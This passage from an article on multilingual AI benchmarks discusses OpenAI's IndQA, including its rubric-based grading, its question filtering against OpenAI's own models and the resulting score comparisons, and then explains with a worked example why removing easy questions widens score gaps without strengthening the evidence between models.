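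The paper also has no results for frontier models, and neither does the project's code page, *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Preference Optimization*. A leading model from 2026 would probably do far better than Gemma 3 4B, but without results we can't tell whether CARE-pro is hard enough to separate the leading models from one another.

### IndQA, a filtered benchmark with frontier scores

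OpenAI's IndQA, from November 2025, has scores for leading models of the time. It contains 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 experts in India, including a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who specializes in Odishan temples. These experts wrote difficult questions about their own regions and fields, so IndQA tests insiders' knowledge rather than what foreigners want to know.

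The experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of grading criteria for each question, with points for each criterion. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a reply meets the first and last, it earns 7 of the 10 points. A model that scores 35 percent has therefore earned 35 percent of the points, but it may have fully answered fewer than 35 percent of the questions.

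OpenAI tried each question on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some of them on GPT-5 after its release. It kept a question only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation website, lists these scores:

| Model | IndQA score | Used as a filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% | for some questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | no |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | no |
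| o3 | 28.1% | yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | no |

OpenAI warns that the filter could disadvantage its own models and makes GPT-5's relative position hard to interpret. On unfiltered questions, o3 could easily beat Grok 4, and GPT-5 might lead Gemini by more.

GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points is also small enough to be luck, because a score near 35 percent on 2,278 questions has a standard error of up to 1 point. The model at the top of a ranking is more likely than most to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much such luck inflates the leader's score on 14 benchmarks, and their corrections ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points.

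OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores between languages, because each language has its own questions. It plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models. But it selected questions that GPT-4o and o3 tended to fail, which lowers their scores, and tried only some of the questions on GPT-5 during selection. Part of the rise from 28.1 percent for o3 to 34.9 percent for GPT-5 may therefore come from this selection.

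Newer models have since replaced all six, but developers have no shared test of Indian languages for comparing them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report results on sets of benchmarks that overlap little, and that no benchmark has been widely adopted.

### Would strong models all score near the top?

The main argument for difficulty filters is that strong models would otherwise get nearly everything right. OpenAI says it built IndQA partly because the best models already have similar, high scores on the translated test MMMLU, which makes it less useful for measuring progress. The problem also affects research that compares rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a study that started with 56 benchmarks and excluded four because they were so easy that they didn't separate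 the models it tested.

But removing easy questions doesn't by itself make a comparison more reliable. Suppose model C correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions about Oman, including all 80 that the filter removes. Model A correctly answers 85, also including those 80. On the full set, they score 90 and 85 percent. On the 20 kept questions, they score 50 and 25 percent. The gap grows from 5 to 25 percentage points, but model C still has only five more correct answers than model A, so the evidence that it is better is no stronger.

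A filter helps if the researchers use it to collect more hard questions. With 100 questions as hard as the 20 they kept, models A and C would differ by about 25 questions instead of five. To find that many, they would have to start with about 500 questions that interest Hindi speakers. They could then rank strong models with much more confidence, but they would still need some of the 400 easy questions to estimate how often a Hindi speaker who asks about Oman gets a good answer.
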